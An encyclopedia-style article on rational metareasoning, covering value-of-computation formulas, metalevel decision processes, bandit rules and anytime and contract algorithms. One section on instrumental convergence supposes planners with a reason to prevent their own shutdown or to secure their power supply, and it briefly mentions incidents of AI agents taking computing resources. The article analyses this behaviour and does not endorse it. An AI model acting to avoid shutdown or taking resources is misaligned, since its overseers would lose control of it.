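# Rational metareasoning: planners that reason about their own computation

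## Planning when thinking costs time

Rational metareasoning is the study of computer programs that decide how much to think, and about what, before they act. Most of these programs are planners, which choose a course of action by comparing possible futures. A planner that computes longer usually finds a better plan, but computing uses time, electricity or money, and sometimes the situation gets worse while the machine runs. Metareasoning is reasoning about this trade-off, and it is rational, in the sense of decision theory, when it maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to computing. The idea grew out of economics and decision analysis in the 1950s and 1960s and became a research programme in artificial intelligence in the late 1980s. Researchers have since applied it to game-playing programs, robots and neural networks that set their own thinking time.

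### What a planner does

A program that plans routes for a parcel company has a model of the actions open to a delivery van, which can drive from any stop to any other, and of how many minutes each drive takes. Its goal is to deliver every parcel, and it judges each way of doing so by total driving time. More generally, a planner uses a utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how desirable they are. While the van stands still, the program searches by stringing actions together into candidate routes, using the model to predict how each would turn out, and keeping the best one so far.

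Real roads are less predictable than that, so planners for uncertain settings need a richer description, commonly a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the cost of each action. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state the agent might end up in, including those where a delivery van finds a bridge closed.

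A van with ten stops can visit them in about 3.6 million different orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second needs four thousandths of a second to check them all, but it needs 22 minutes for fifteen stops and 77 years for twenty. Better exact methods rule out most orders without checking them and handle twenty stops easily, but on hard instances their running time still grows exponentially with the number of stops. Traffic and customers who are only home after four make the problem harder. The same exponential growth appears in game playing, robot path planning and most other problems that involve a sequence of decisions. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), exact solution is intractable in almost all realistic cases, and perhaps the most popular alternative is to simulate a limited number of the possible futures and pick a move that looks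 good.

So a planner has to stop before its plan is perfect. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues argue in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that the world usually keeps changing while a program plans. The textbook picture of online planning, in which a program alternates between planning and acting, assumes that the world waits. A drone has to use power to hold its position while it plans, or else it drifts. A Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching makes better decisions the longer it computes, until the storm arrives and damages it. A probe on its final approach to a comet can plan a safer landing with more time, but if it takes too long, the comet flies out of range.

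### The object level and the metalevel

Suppose the parcel van is loaded and the driver is waiting for a route. After one second of search, the planner has a route that takes 190 minutes. After half a minute, it has one that takes 170. That half minute was worth the wait, but judging by earlier mornings, another ten minutes of search would shorten the route by only about two more minutes, so the van should leave now. To make that judgement, a person or part of the program must know how quickly this search method improves its routes, as well as the map and the parcels.

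The planner must choose what to compute as well as when to stop. It could spend its next second rearranging the crowded stops in the town centre, testing whether the other bridge is quicker, or refining its estimate for a route that already looks an hour worse than the best one. The last option is almost certainly a waste, because the van will not take that route whatever the refined estimate is. Older game-playing programs waste effort in a similar way. According to Hay and colleagues, they typically explore moves in a fixed order to a set depth, when they could choose better moves with the same effort by concentrating on the sequences that help to decide between the candidates. Even an accurate computation is useful only if it might change the final decision for the better. The value of computation is the expected improvement in that decision minus the loss from the time spent computing.

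Researchers distinguish two levels of decision problem. The object level is the reasoning that chooses an action or plan in the world, such as comparing one route with another. The metalevel is the reasoning that chooses which object-level computation to run next, or whether to stop. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, add a "ground level" below these for the actions themselves, such as driving. They also divide the metalevel's work into control, which means deciding how much reasoning to do and of what sort, and monitoring, which can be as simple as recording how well each algorithm has performed in the past. The figure from "earlier mornings" would come from this kind of monitoring.

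*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives a medical example that makes the division easier to see. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she has only mild respiratory distress, the ventilator could harm her, because it may take a long time to wean her off it and a long hospital stay exposes her to pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her at once, she runs a high risk of cardiac arrest.

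At the object level, the program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a patient's symptoms, using a large network of medical propositions and the probabilities that connect them. If the probability of failure is above a certain threshold, treatment is the better action. Exact calculation in such networks can take time exponential in their size, so the program uses methods that gradually narrow down the probability while the patient struggles to breathe. At the metalevel, it must choose whether to recommend an action now, based on its current best estimate, or keep computing.

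Horvitz and colleagues assume that delay harms the patient only if she really is in failure, so the harm from further computation depends on what the program has to determine. When failure is improbable, there is time to compute. The expected harm from each second of delay rises with the probability of failure, although by the time failure looks probable, the program may already have enough evidence to act. A fixed time limit, which an engineer might try first, takes none of this into account.

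The metalevel also uses computing time, and a program that took a long time to decide whether to deliberate would defeat its own purpose. Practical designs therefore use quick, approximate estimates at the metalevel.

### Where the idea came from

This line of work began with a criticism of standard economic theory, which described an "economic man" who always picks the best available option, however hard it is to find. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing this figure with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have. This is called bounded rationality, and Simon's *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines it as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits in knowledge and computational capacity.

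Simon's best-known suggestion was satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough. A satisficing dispatcher might send the van off with the first route that takes under three hours. This rule takes little computation to apply and is often sensible. But the dispatcher doesn't estimate how much another minute of search would improve the route, so he will sometimes stop just before finding a large, easy improvement and at other times search all morning for a three-hour route that does not exist.

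Methods for valuing the search itself came from a different tradition. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard showed how to value a piece of information before buying it, by estimating how much better one would expect to decide with it than without it. James Matheson applied this idea to analysis in 1968. A calculation brings in no outside data, but it can still change a decision, so one can estimate its value beforehand and compare that with its cost. Matheson demonstrated this on a bidding problem for several methods, including Monte Carlo analysis, which estimates a quantity from random samples. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed that a chess program could use such values to control its search.

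Good also introduced the terms Type I and Type II rationality. Horvitz and colleagues explain Type I rationality as reasoning that follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and other resources it uses. Type II rationality takes those resources into account. For example, a Type I dispatcher finds the best route even if the search delays the van until sunset, while a Type II dispatcher sends the van out once further search is no longer worth the delay.

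The literature doesn't agree on when Good drew this distinction. Horvitz and colleagues date it to 1952, Hay and colleagues place it after the chess proposal of 1968, and Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, cite an article of 1971. More importantly, the definitions also differ. Horvitz and colleagues require only that behaviour takes account of the costs of reasoning, whereas Hay and colleagues reserve the term for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally, a standard that is very hard to meet. Many programs meet the looser one.

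Artificial intelligence researchers took up the subject seriously in the late 1980s, when probability and decision theory were becoming more influential in the field. At Stanford, Eric Horvitz and colleagues did the medical work described above as part of a project called Protos, and Horvitz used the phrase "rational metareasoning" in the title of *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions Under Bounded Resources* (1989). Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied planning under time pressure with anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they are interrupted. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald probably took the most general view, treating the computations themselves as a sequence of decisions. They gave the program an explicit model of what each computation might return and tried the approach on the board game Othello, with results that Hay and colleagues call encouraging.

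Some later researchers ran into the same problem while working on other things. Go programs from 2006 onwards chose moves by simulating many random games, so they needed a rule for choosing which game to simulate next. Software that automates machine learning has to choose which learning methods to try on a dataset, usually under a time limit. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that this is a metalevel decision, and that one such program, ML-Plan, already reasons about when to stop looking for new candidates and start choosing among the ones it has. It seems to them that such tools don't make these decisions in a provably optimal way, partly because the designers haven't thought of them as metareasoning.

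### What a planner represents about itself

Any system that does metareasoning has to represent something about its own workings, however crudely. For example, a route planner's estimate that ten more minutes of search would save two minutes of driving is an estimate about the planner itself. In Lin and colleagues' mathematics, the choice between thinking and acting depends on both the state of the world and the current configuration of the planning program, which they describe as the agent's "state of mind".

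The time planning takes matters to a separate debate about the risks of advanced AI. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful, such as survival and more resources. For example, a program that delivers parcels and one that proves theorems would both achieve less if someone switched them off, so each would have a reason to prevent that.

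The arguments for this thesis seem to require an agent that represents itself, since a planner can hardly protect its own operation as a step in a plan if its model of the world doesn't include that operation. Metareasoning appears to supply part of this self-representation, but the question is whether reasoning about its own resources really brings a planner closer to the kind the arguments require.

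A planner can represent itself in two senses. Its computation model consists of its estimates of how long its own computations will take and how much they will improve its plan. The parcel planner's might be a small table that gives, for each number of stops, the minutes of driving that another minute of search usually saves. A self-model represents the planner as part of the world, so that it can predict how its actions affect its own operation. Suppose the planner runs on a server at the depot, and one of today's parcels is a battery without which that server will lose power at noon. A planner with only the table would treat the battery like any other parcel, but one with a self-model can predict that if the battery comes last, it won't be running in the afternoon to reroute the vans around traffic. It may then put the battery first, simply to deliver the other parcels on time.

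The planner with the table does not represent a server, a power supply or an afternoon when no planner is running. The formal set-up of Lin and colleagues has a similar limit. In it, only thinking, and not action in the world, changes the configuration of the planning program, so a rover described this way could not represent a drive that damages its own computer.

Neither term is standard, and the research literature divides the subject a little differently. Cox and Raja (2008), in their introduction to a collection of workshop papers on metareasoning, listed metalevel control and "models of self" as separate categories, which suggests that people in the field also saw two topics. They note elsewhere that the basic choice between acting and reasoning further requires no perception of the outside world. But their models of self cover an agent's mental abilities, its body and its relations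 to others. One of their examples is a robot footballer that finds it is good at planning but getting weak at passing, and so aspires to become a coach. The robot's knowledge that it plans well is close to a computation model, while its knowledge that its passing has declined is knowledge of itself as a thing in the world. We can't tell from the definitions whether an agent could learn the first without the second, or whether learning one makes the other easy to learn.

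The evidence comes from formal theory and argument, controlled experiments, and incidents in which AI agents extended or took computing resources. A theorem holds for every planner that fits its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a given working system fits them. Experiments show how particular programs use computing time when researchers change the penalty for using it, mostly on small, artificial tasks. The incidents are closest to the behaviour that worries people, but they are also the hardest evidence to interpret, because nobody held the other conditions fixed and the same act can come from a self-model, a habit picked up in training, or a badly worded instruction.

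## How the value of a computation is calculated

A planner can judge a delivery route by its consequences in the world. A computation takes time and changes the planner's estimates, but it doesn't move any parcels. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, still gave each search step a utility in the same units as the utility of an action in the world, by deriving it from the action the planner takes afterwards.

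### Russell and Wefald's formula

At any moment the planner has a current best action, the one it would take if it had to stop thinking now. Call this action α. Suppose the planner first runs a computation S, and that with the result in hand the best action is α′, which may or may not be the same as α. The benefit of S is the utility of α′ minus the utility of α, both judged with the new information. The value of S is this benefit minus the cost of the time it took:

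value of S = U(α′) − U(α) − TC(S)

Here U is utility and TC is the time cost. In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of the theory from Russell and Wefald's book, Liu (1999) writes that the formula assumes, for simplicity, that a delay reduces utility by an amount that depends only on its length, whichever action follows. This assumption suits a van standing at a depot but suits the intensive-care patient less well, because a second's delay harms her only if she is in respiratory failure.

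The planner doesn't know what S will return, or it wouldn't need to run it. So it averages the benefit over the possible results, weighting each by its probability. Suppose S can change only the estimate for one action other than α. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the average for this case:

expected benefit = ∫ (x − a) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than a

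In this formula, a is the estimated utility of the current best action, α, and p(x) is the probability density of the other action's new estimate. Values of x below a contribute nothing, because the planner would stay with α.

In a made-up example, the parcel van's best route so far takes 170 minutes and another is estimated to take 180. The planner could spend one minute checking the second route street by street. Based on earlier checks, the estimate has a one-third chance of falling to 160 minutes and a two-thirds chance of rising to 190. If it falls, the van switches routes and saves ten minutes; otherwise it keeps to the 170-minute route. The expected benefit is therefore a third of ten minutes, or 3⅓ minutes. If a minute of waiting is as bad as a minute of driving, subtracting the minute spent checking leaves a value of 2⅓ minutes. If the check took four minutes, its value would be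 negative.

Checking the route that already looks best can also be useful. Suppose there is a one-quarter chance that the 170-minute route will actually take 200 minutes, and otherwise it will take 160. If the check shows that it will take 200, the van can switch to the 180-minute route and save 20 minutes, so the expected benefit of checking is five minutes.

Under the metalevel rule, the planner calculates the expected value of every available computation, runs the one with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats. When no computation has positive value, it takes the action that now looks best. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used this rule and beat a conventional search program while examining fewer positions.

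### Computations that cannot change the choice

Before the check, the planner's estimate for the second route is 180 minutes. Averaged over the possible results (160 a third of the time, 190 the rest), it is still 180 afterwards. A planner with consistent probabilities can never expect a computation to make a particular action look better. Sezener and Dayan (2020) point out in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* that this might seem paradoxical, since it leaves unclear why anyone would compute. Computing is useful because the planner picks the best action after its estimates have changed, and the expected value of the best estimate can rise even though the expected value of each estimate stays the same.

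A computation that can't change the choice, such as refining the estimate for a route that is far too slow, has zero benefit. Its value is negative because it still takes time.

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that the expected benefit of a computation is never negative, because the planner can always ignore the result. So in this theory, a computation can have negative value only because of its cost. But the proof uses the planner's own probabilities, and Tuisov acknowledges that if these are wrong, the planner may rank its computations badly.

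In games, this reasoning can rule out large parts of a search. Suppose a chess program rates its current best move at 4 points. A second move allows the opponent two replies, which leave the program with 3 points and 3.5 points. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program, so the second move is worth 3. Searching further into the 3.5-point reply can't raise this value, because the opponent can still choose the 3-point reply. Searching further into the 3-point reply might raise it, but only to 3.5, because the opponent would then switch to the other reply. So neither computation alone can bring the second move above 4 points.

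Russell works out such tests for positions at any depth. A change in the estimate for a deep position can affect the first move only through the choices both players make in between, and each choice can block it. Alpha-beta search, the classic way for game programs to skip useless branches, uses the same blocking.

Tuisov proves that running whichever computation is expected to remove the most uncertainty can be arbitrarily bad, though this rule is simpler and many algorithms do something like it. For example, suppose a planner has no idea which of two parallel streets is quicker, and the slower one takes a minute longer. It is also 90 per cent sure that a lifting bridge will be down when the van arrives, but if the bridge is up, the van loses an hour compared with going round. Working out which street is quicker removes one bit of uncertainty and saves half a minute on average. Working out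 the bridge's position from the tide tables removes less than half a bit but saves six minutes on average. Information sets only an upper limit on a computation's value: when the possible losses are bounded, a computation that yields very little information can't be worth much.

### The single-step and subtree-independence assumptions

In the chess example, neither reply is worth examining alone, but examining both might show that the second move is better. So the value of a computation depends on what the planner computes next. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) gives the example of a chess player short of time who ignores a complicated move because she can't think through all its consequences. Starting to analyze that move would be worthwhile only if she could finish.

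Russell and Wefald's full definition of a computation's value averages over all the sequences of computations that might follow it, weighted by how likely the planner is to run each one. To use this definition exactly, the metalevel would have to plan all its future computations, including its response to every possible result. Tuisov notes that this is generally as hard as the original search problem.

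The single-step assumption simplifies the calculation by valuing each computation as if it were the last. A planner following this one-step policy considers only the immediate results of each available computation and the action it would take after each result. Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the assumption is untenable in general, but it requires little computation, and people still use it. *DeepJEPA* (2026), for example, describes a neural network that predicts the effects of actions and keeps refining each prediction while the estimated gain from one more update exceeds a set threshold.

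The second assumption is subtree independence, under which each computation affects the estimate of only one object-level action. The name comes from game search, where every possible first move has its own tree of continuations. Because the other estimates stay fixed, the planner compares one uncertain number with one fixed number, so the integral above needs only p(x) and a. If one computation could change all the estimates, the planner would need the joint probability of their new values to work out the expected value of the highest. Two van routes that cross the same bridge violate the assumption, because a calculation about the bridge changes the estimates for both.

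### Deliberation as a Markov decision process

Hay and colleagues model the whole sequence of computations as a single Markov decision process, which uses the same states, actions, probabilities and costs that planners use to describe uncertain settings. The solution is again a policy, which specifies an action for every state.

In an ordinary planning problem the states are states of the world, such as the positions of the vans. In the metalevel version a state is the list of results that the planner's computations have returned so far, which is empty at the start. In each state the planner either runs an available computation or stops. Running a computation costs a fixed amount c and adds one result to the list, with probabilities that depend on the results already there. Stopping ends the process and pays the highest expected utility among the object-level options, given everything on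 the list. If N is the number of computations the planner ends up running, then

value of a policy = expected utility of the option chosen − c × expected N

The optimal policy makes this as large as possible from every state.

Suppose a game program has to choose between two moves. The first is known to win half the time. The second has an unknown win rate, so the program treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can simulate games that begin with the second move, each ending in a win or a loss. After s wins in n simulated games, standard probability theory gives an estimated win rate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any simulation, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss.

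Suppose each simulated game carries a penalty of 0.01, equivalent to one percentage point of winning chance. If the program simulates one game and wins, it plays the second move, with an estimated 2/3 chance of winning. If it loses, it plays the first move, with a 1/2 chance. The average of these chances is 7/12, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) better than choosing at once. That gain is about eight times the penalty, so the program should simulate at least one game.

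### A bound on the amount of computation

To see how long the program should continue, suppose it could learn the second move's true win rate without any computation. Half the time that rate would be above 1/2, and in those cases it would average 3/4, an improvement of 1/4. The expected improvement is therefore 1/8, which decision theorists call the value of perfect information.

Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example this is 0.125/0.01, or 12.5 simulated games. Computation can't improve the choice by more than perfect information would, so a policy that ran more computations than this on average would do worse than stopping immediately, and so wouldn't be optimal.

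The bound applies to the average number of computations. For a problem like this one, with a single unknown option and win-or-lose simulations, Hay and colleagues also prove that no run of the optimal policy uses more than 1/(4c) − 3 computations, which is 22 here.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the second move wins either one third or two thirds of its games, with equal prior probability. The decision to continue then depends only on the difference between wins and losses so far. If the penalty for each simulation is suitably low, the optimal policy continues until either wins or losses lead by two. Whenever wins and losses are equal, the program faces the same choice as at the start, because the penalties already incurred don't depend on what it does next. If a simulation was worth running at the start, another is still worth running.

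A run can therefore become arbitrarily long, and even a rational planner can use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, though, and the policy eventually stops with probability one.

### Why the one-step policy stops too early

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step policy never computes where the optimal policy would stop. Running one computation and then stopping is among the plans available to the optimal policy, so if that plan is better than stopping now, the optimal policy won't stop now either. However, the one-step policy can stop when the optimal policy would continue.

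In the first game example, the one-step policy stops after a single simulated win because no result of one more simulation would improve the choice. The win raises the estimate for the second move to 2/3. If the program won another simulation, it would keep this move, and if it lost, the estimate would fall to 1/2, which only ties with the first move.

But two losses in a row would bring the estimate down to 2/5, and the program would gain 1/10 by switching. The chance of that is one in six, so the expected benefit is 1/60, or about 0.0167. The program always runs the first simulation, but it runs the second only if it loses the first, which has a one in three chance. The expected cost is therefore about 0.0133, slightly less than the expected benefit, so it is worth continuing.

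The error from valuing one simulation at a time grows as evidence accumulates. If a program has already simulated a move 100 times and won half the games, one more win raises the move's estimated win rate by about half a percentage point, which isn't enough to overtake a rival move at 55 per cent. Tolpin and Shimony (2012) report in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* that the one-step value of a simulation in tree search is frequently zero for this reason, even when a batch of simulations would be worth the computing time.

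*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for an emergency manager who runs tornado simulations to decide which cities to evacuate. Failing to evacuate a city that needed it is so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people where they are, while two or more could. The paper adds that the one-step policy is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

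*Learning When to Think* (2026) has a recursion that makes the difference easy to calculate for a network that refines its answer in steps. Let W be the value of stopping at a given step, and F the best value obtainable from that step onwards, ignoring costs already paid. Then

F now = the larger of (W now) and (F at the next step − c)

Suppose the answer is worth 10 at first, still 10 after one step and 13 after two, and each step costs 1. A one-step policy stops immediately with 10, because the first step doesn't improve the answer. Working backwards from the end gives an F of 13 after two steps, 12 after one and 11 at the start. Continuing is therefore better, since 11 is more than the 10 from stopping.

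A computation can also be valuable because it makes others possible. Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with two rooms, one with two boxes of money and one with five. You choose a room and may then take the money from one box. The rooms are equally good if you have to pick the box blindly, but the room with five is better if you can look inside the boxes first. If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a blind choice yields 50 on average, the best of two boxes 67 and the best of five 83. A planner that ignores its later opportunities to compute will undervalue the room with five boxes, and parts of a search tree in the same way.

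Another theorem supports the one-step policy. If that policy would stop in the current state and in every state the planner could reach from there by computing, the optimal policy stops too. Hay and colleagues use this theorem to derive the limit of 22 simulations. Once the program has simulated 22 games, no single further game is worth simulating, whatever the results so far, and that remains true however many more it simulates.

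### The blinkered policy

Hay and colleagues propose a compromise between the one-step policy and the optimal one. Their "blinkered" policy considers sequences of computations of any length, but each sequence can concern only one option. For each option, it finds the best way to continue if all further computation concerns that option and the others keep their current estimates. It then runs the first computation of the continuation with the highest value.

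The blinkered policy requires that each computation affect only one option, as under subtree independence. A problem with many options then splits into small ones, each with one uncertain option and one fixed alternative, the best current estimate among the others. The game program's choice between a known and an unknown move already has this form, so the blinkered policy is optimal there and would run the extra simulations that the one-step policy misses. With 25 unknown moves, the planner solves the small problem in advance for a range of values of the fixed alternative and looks up the answer for each move. Hay and colleagues used 129 such values between 0 and 1 and interpolated between them. The work of preparing this table grows with the square of 1/c and does not depend on the number of moves.

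The blinkered value of a computation always lies between its one-step value and its true value. It falls short of the true value when the benefit comes from combining results about different options. Callaway and colleagues add that the method is much harder to scale up than the one-step policy and doesn't apply directly to planning sequences of actions. The second limitation is unsurprising, since different plans usually share steps.

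### Why bandit rules solve a different problem

The Go programs of the previous section chose their simulations with a rule from another field. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. A popular rule called UCB1 gives each machine a score and pulls the one with the highest:

score = average payout so far + √(k × log n / m)

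Here n is the total number of pulls, m is the number of pulls of this machine, and k is a constant. The second term is large for machines the gambler has rarely tried, so a gambler following the rule returns to them from time to time. UCT, the method used in the Go programs, applies UCB1 at every level of a search tree.

A gambler loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine, but a planner that simulates a bad move loses only computing time, usually the same amount as for a good move. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates this difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers. A company that tests several face cream formulas before selling one cares only about the quality of the formula it chooses.

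The gambler and the doctor want low cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all trials compared with always using the best option. The cream company and the planner want low simple regret, the shortfall of the final choice alone. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the cumulative regret a rule guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in some problems. To keep cumulative regret low, a rule may try each inferior option only about log n times in n trials. Simple regret falls as fast as possible only if every option gets a fixed share of the trials. It falls exponentially with equal sampling of all options, but at best as a power of n with UCB-type rules.

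This result applies to large numbers of samples. Bubeck and colleagues find that with small or moderate numbers, UCB-type rules can still choose better than equal sampling, which may partly explain why these rules worked in Go.

Hay and colleagues conclude that a bandit rule neglects options that currently look poor, even though examining one of them again might change the decision. The rule also lacks a stopping condition, because it assumes the gambler plays forever, whereas a planner must decide when to stop. Tuisov shows that one can still derive UCT from the value of computation through a series of approximations. The derivation replaces a simulation's effect on the first move with its effect on the choice at each point in the tree, and then replaces expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each option. Among other things, this discards the size of the gap between the leading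 first moves, which largely determines whether another simulation can matter.

Bandit rules are better suited to positions deeper in the tree. As Tolpin and Shimony explain, the planner doesn't have to choose a move there yet. It needs a good estimate of the position's value, and low cumulative regret is a reasonable proxy for that. They therefore suggest changing the rule only at the first move. Hay and colleagues' program did this and won most of its games against plain UCT.

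### An example with three options

Bandit problems have another convenient property that metalevel problems lack. For a standard class of bandits, the statistician John Gittins proved that one can calculate a number for each machine, called an index, from that machine's history alone, and that always pulling the machine with the highest index is optimal. If computations had indices, a planner could rate each one separately instead of comparing them in context. Hay and colleagues give a small example in which no such index exists.

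A planner chooses among three options. Option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 with equal odds, so it is worth 0 on average. Option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75 with equal odds, so it is worth 1 on average. Option 3 has a known value L. The planner can observe the exact value of option 1 or option 2, and each observation reduces its payoff by 0.2. It may also choose an option without observing it.

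Let L be 0. Without observing, the planner would choose option 2 and expect 1. If it observes option 1, half the time it finds 1.5 and switches, gaining 0.5. Otherwise it stays with option 2. The expected benefit is 0.25, so the one-step value is +0.05. If it observes option 2 instead, it finds at least 0.25, which is still better than the 0 it expects from either alternative. The observation can't change the choice, so its one-step value is −0.20.

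Now let L be 1. Observing option 1 is still worth +0.05. But if the planner observes option 2 and finds 0.25, it can now take option 3 and get 1. Half the time it ends up with 1.75 and half the time with 1, an average of 1.375. The benefit is 0.375 and the one-step value is +0.175. Observing option 2 is now the better computation, although options 1 and 2 have not changed.

The order also flips when the planner takes later observations into account. In the table, each value is relative to choosing at once.

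| L | First observation | One-step value | Value if the planner continues optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Option 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0 | Option 2 | −0.20 | +0.0125 |
| 1 | Option 1 | +0.05 | +0.1375 |
| 1 | Option 2 | +0.175 | +0.20 |

The second row also shows a case where the blinkered policy underestimates the value of an observation. When L is 0, observing option 2 first has a small positive value, because if the planner finds 0.25, it should then observe option 1. The blinkered value is still −0.20 because that useful next step involves a different option.

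The indices for options 1 and 2 would each depend only on that option, so changing L would change neither index. The planner would therefore make the same observation first in both cases, and in one case that would be the wrong choice.

Economists study a closely related problem called Pandora's box, in which a person can pay to open each box and may take one prize. In 1979 Martin Weitzman showed that an index does work if she must open a box before taking its contents. A box's index is the sure amount that would leave her indifferent between taking that amount and paying to open the box. For the options above, the index is 1.1 for option 1 and 1.35 for option 2, so she would open option 2 first whether L is 0 or 1. In the example of Hay and colleagues, the planner may take option 2 unopened, which makes it better to look at option 1 when L is 0.

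*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard once Pandora may take a box unopened, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) shows that an optimal policy needs only two fixed orders of inspection and switches from one to the other at most once, but finding the right orders is hard. Both papers also give methods that come as close to the optimum as desired in a reasonable time, though greater accuracy takes longer.

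### What the formalism represents about the planner

The metalevel decision process of Hay and colleagues contains these facts about the planner:

- the computations it can run in each state, along with the option to stop;
- the results its computations have returned so far;
- the probability of each possible result of the next computation;
- the cost c of running one.

About the world, it contains only the uncertain utility of each object-level option. This makes it a computation model in a very pure form.

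The decision process does not include the computer that runs the computations, its power supply, or the operators who could switch it off or give it more processors. The designer sets the cost c as a constant. Hay and colleagues call this a simplification and say that a deadline can be added by recording the elapsed time in the state, but no action in the process lowers c or postpones the deadline. Callaway and colleagues specify that computations have "no external effects", and Tuisov excludes any procedure in which a thinking step changes the outside world.

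The process also ends when the planner stops computing and acts. A designer could include "buy a faster server" among the object-level options and give it a utility, which the planner would compare with the others. But the planner couldn't work out that the server would speed up its later computations, because the formalism doesn't include any computation after the planner acts.

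## Algorithms that can be stopped early and how long to run them

In the decision process of Hay and colleagues, the planner chooses every computation separately. Often a designer already has a complete search program and only needs to decide how long to run it. This metalevel problem is much smaller, because the planner only has to estimate how much its answer improves with more computing time.

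### A route that improves while the program runs

The anytime algorithms that Dean and Boddy studied can return an answer whenever they are interrupted. One later example is built on A* (pronounced "A star"), the standard method for finding the shortest route on a map. For each place it has reached, A* adds the distance travelled to get there to a heuristic, an estimate of the distance remaining. It then expands the place with the lowest total, looking at all its neighbours, and repeats this until the goal has the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates, as with straight-line distance, the route it finds is the shortest.

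Multiplying the heuristic by a number above 1, say 2.5, makes the search favour places that look close to the goal. It usually finds a route after far fewer expansions. This route may not be the shortest, but it is at most 2.5 times as long as the shortest one. The limit holds because, until the search ends, some place on the shortest route is always waiting to be expanded, and its inflated total is at most 2.5 times the length of that route. The search ends only when the goal has the lowest total, so the route it returns can't be longer than that either.

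In *ARA*, Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun repeat this search with smaller and smaller multipliers, ending at 1, when the route is optimal. To avoid redoing most of the work each time, their algorithm, Anytime Repairing A*, keeps the costs it has already worked out and a list of the places to which it found a cheaper path after expanding them. The next search starts from that list, because a cheaper path to one place may mean cheaper paths to its neighbours.

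In a small grid example, the first search uses a multiplier of 2.5 and expands 13 cells. Repairing the route for a multiplier of 1.5 takes one more expansion, whereas a new search would take 15. The final repair takes nine, for a total of 23 expansions. A single search for the optimal route takes 20, but it returns no route until it finishes.

Likhachev and colleagues also tested the algorithm on an outdoor robot that had to cross an area about 90 by 90 metres. The plan had to include the robot's position, orientation and speed, which gave over 20 million possible states. Finding the optimal plan took 11.2 seconds, whereas the anytime search found a usable plan in 0.56 seconds. Twenty-five seconds after receiving its goal, a robot with the optimal planner was still near the start, while one with the anytime search was much further along and its plan had become optimal on the way.

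### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

A contract algorithm needs to know its running time in advance and may have nothing useful to return if it is stopped early. For example, a program given ten minutes to plan a delivery round might spend three minutes dividing the stops into districts and seven ordering the stops within each district. If the van has to leave after five minutes, there is no route. Contract algorithms are typically much easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones, according to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018).

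A planner can turn a contract algorithm into an anytime algorithm by restarting it with twice as much time after each run. It runs the algorithm for one minute, then two, four, eight and so on, and always keeps the answer from the longest run it has finished. The runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes take 31 minutes together, and the 32-minute run ends at minute 63. If the planner is interrupted just before that, it has to return the 16-minute answer after nearly 63 minutes. That is about 3.9 times as long as the 16 minutes a planner with advance notice would have needed for the same answer.

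The same calculation works at every stage. A run of length 2ᵏ ends at time 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, and it remains the longest finished run until time 2ᵏ⁺² − 1. Dividing that time by 2ᵏ gives slightly less than four. If each run were r times as long as the one before, the worst ratio would approach

r² / (r − 1)

This is 4.5 when each run is either three times or one and a half times as long as the last. Its minimum is 4, when each run is twice as long as the last (r = 2).

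*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) credits the doubling method to 1991 work by Russell and Zilberstein and notes that no schedule has a better guarantee than a factor of four. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach this guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover an interruption before the first run has finished, when there is no answer yet. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the factor as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions, since a processor four times as fast would make up for the loss.

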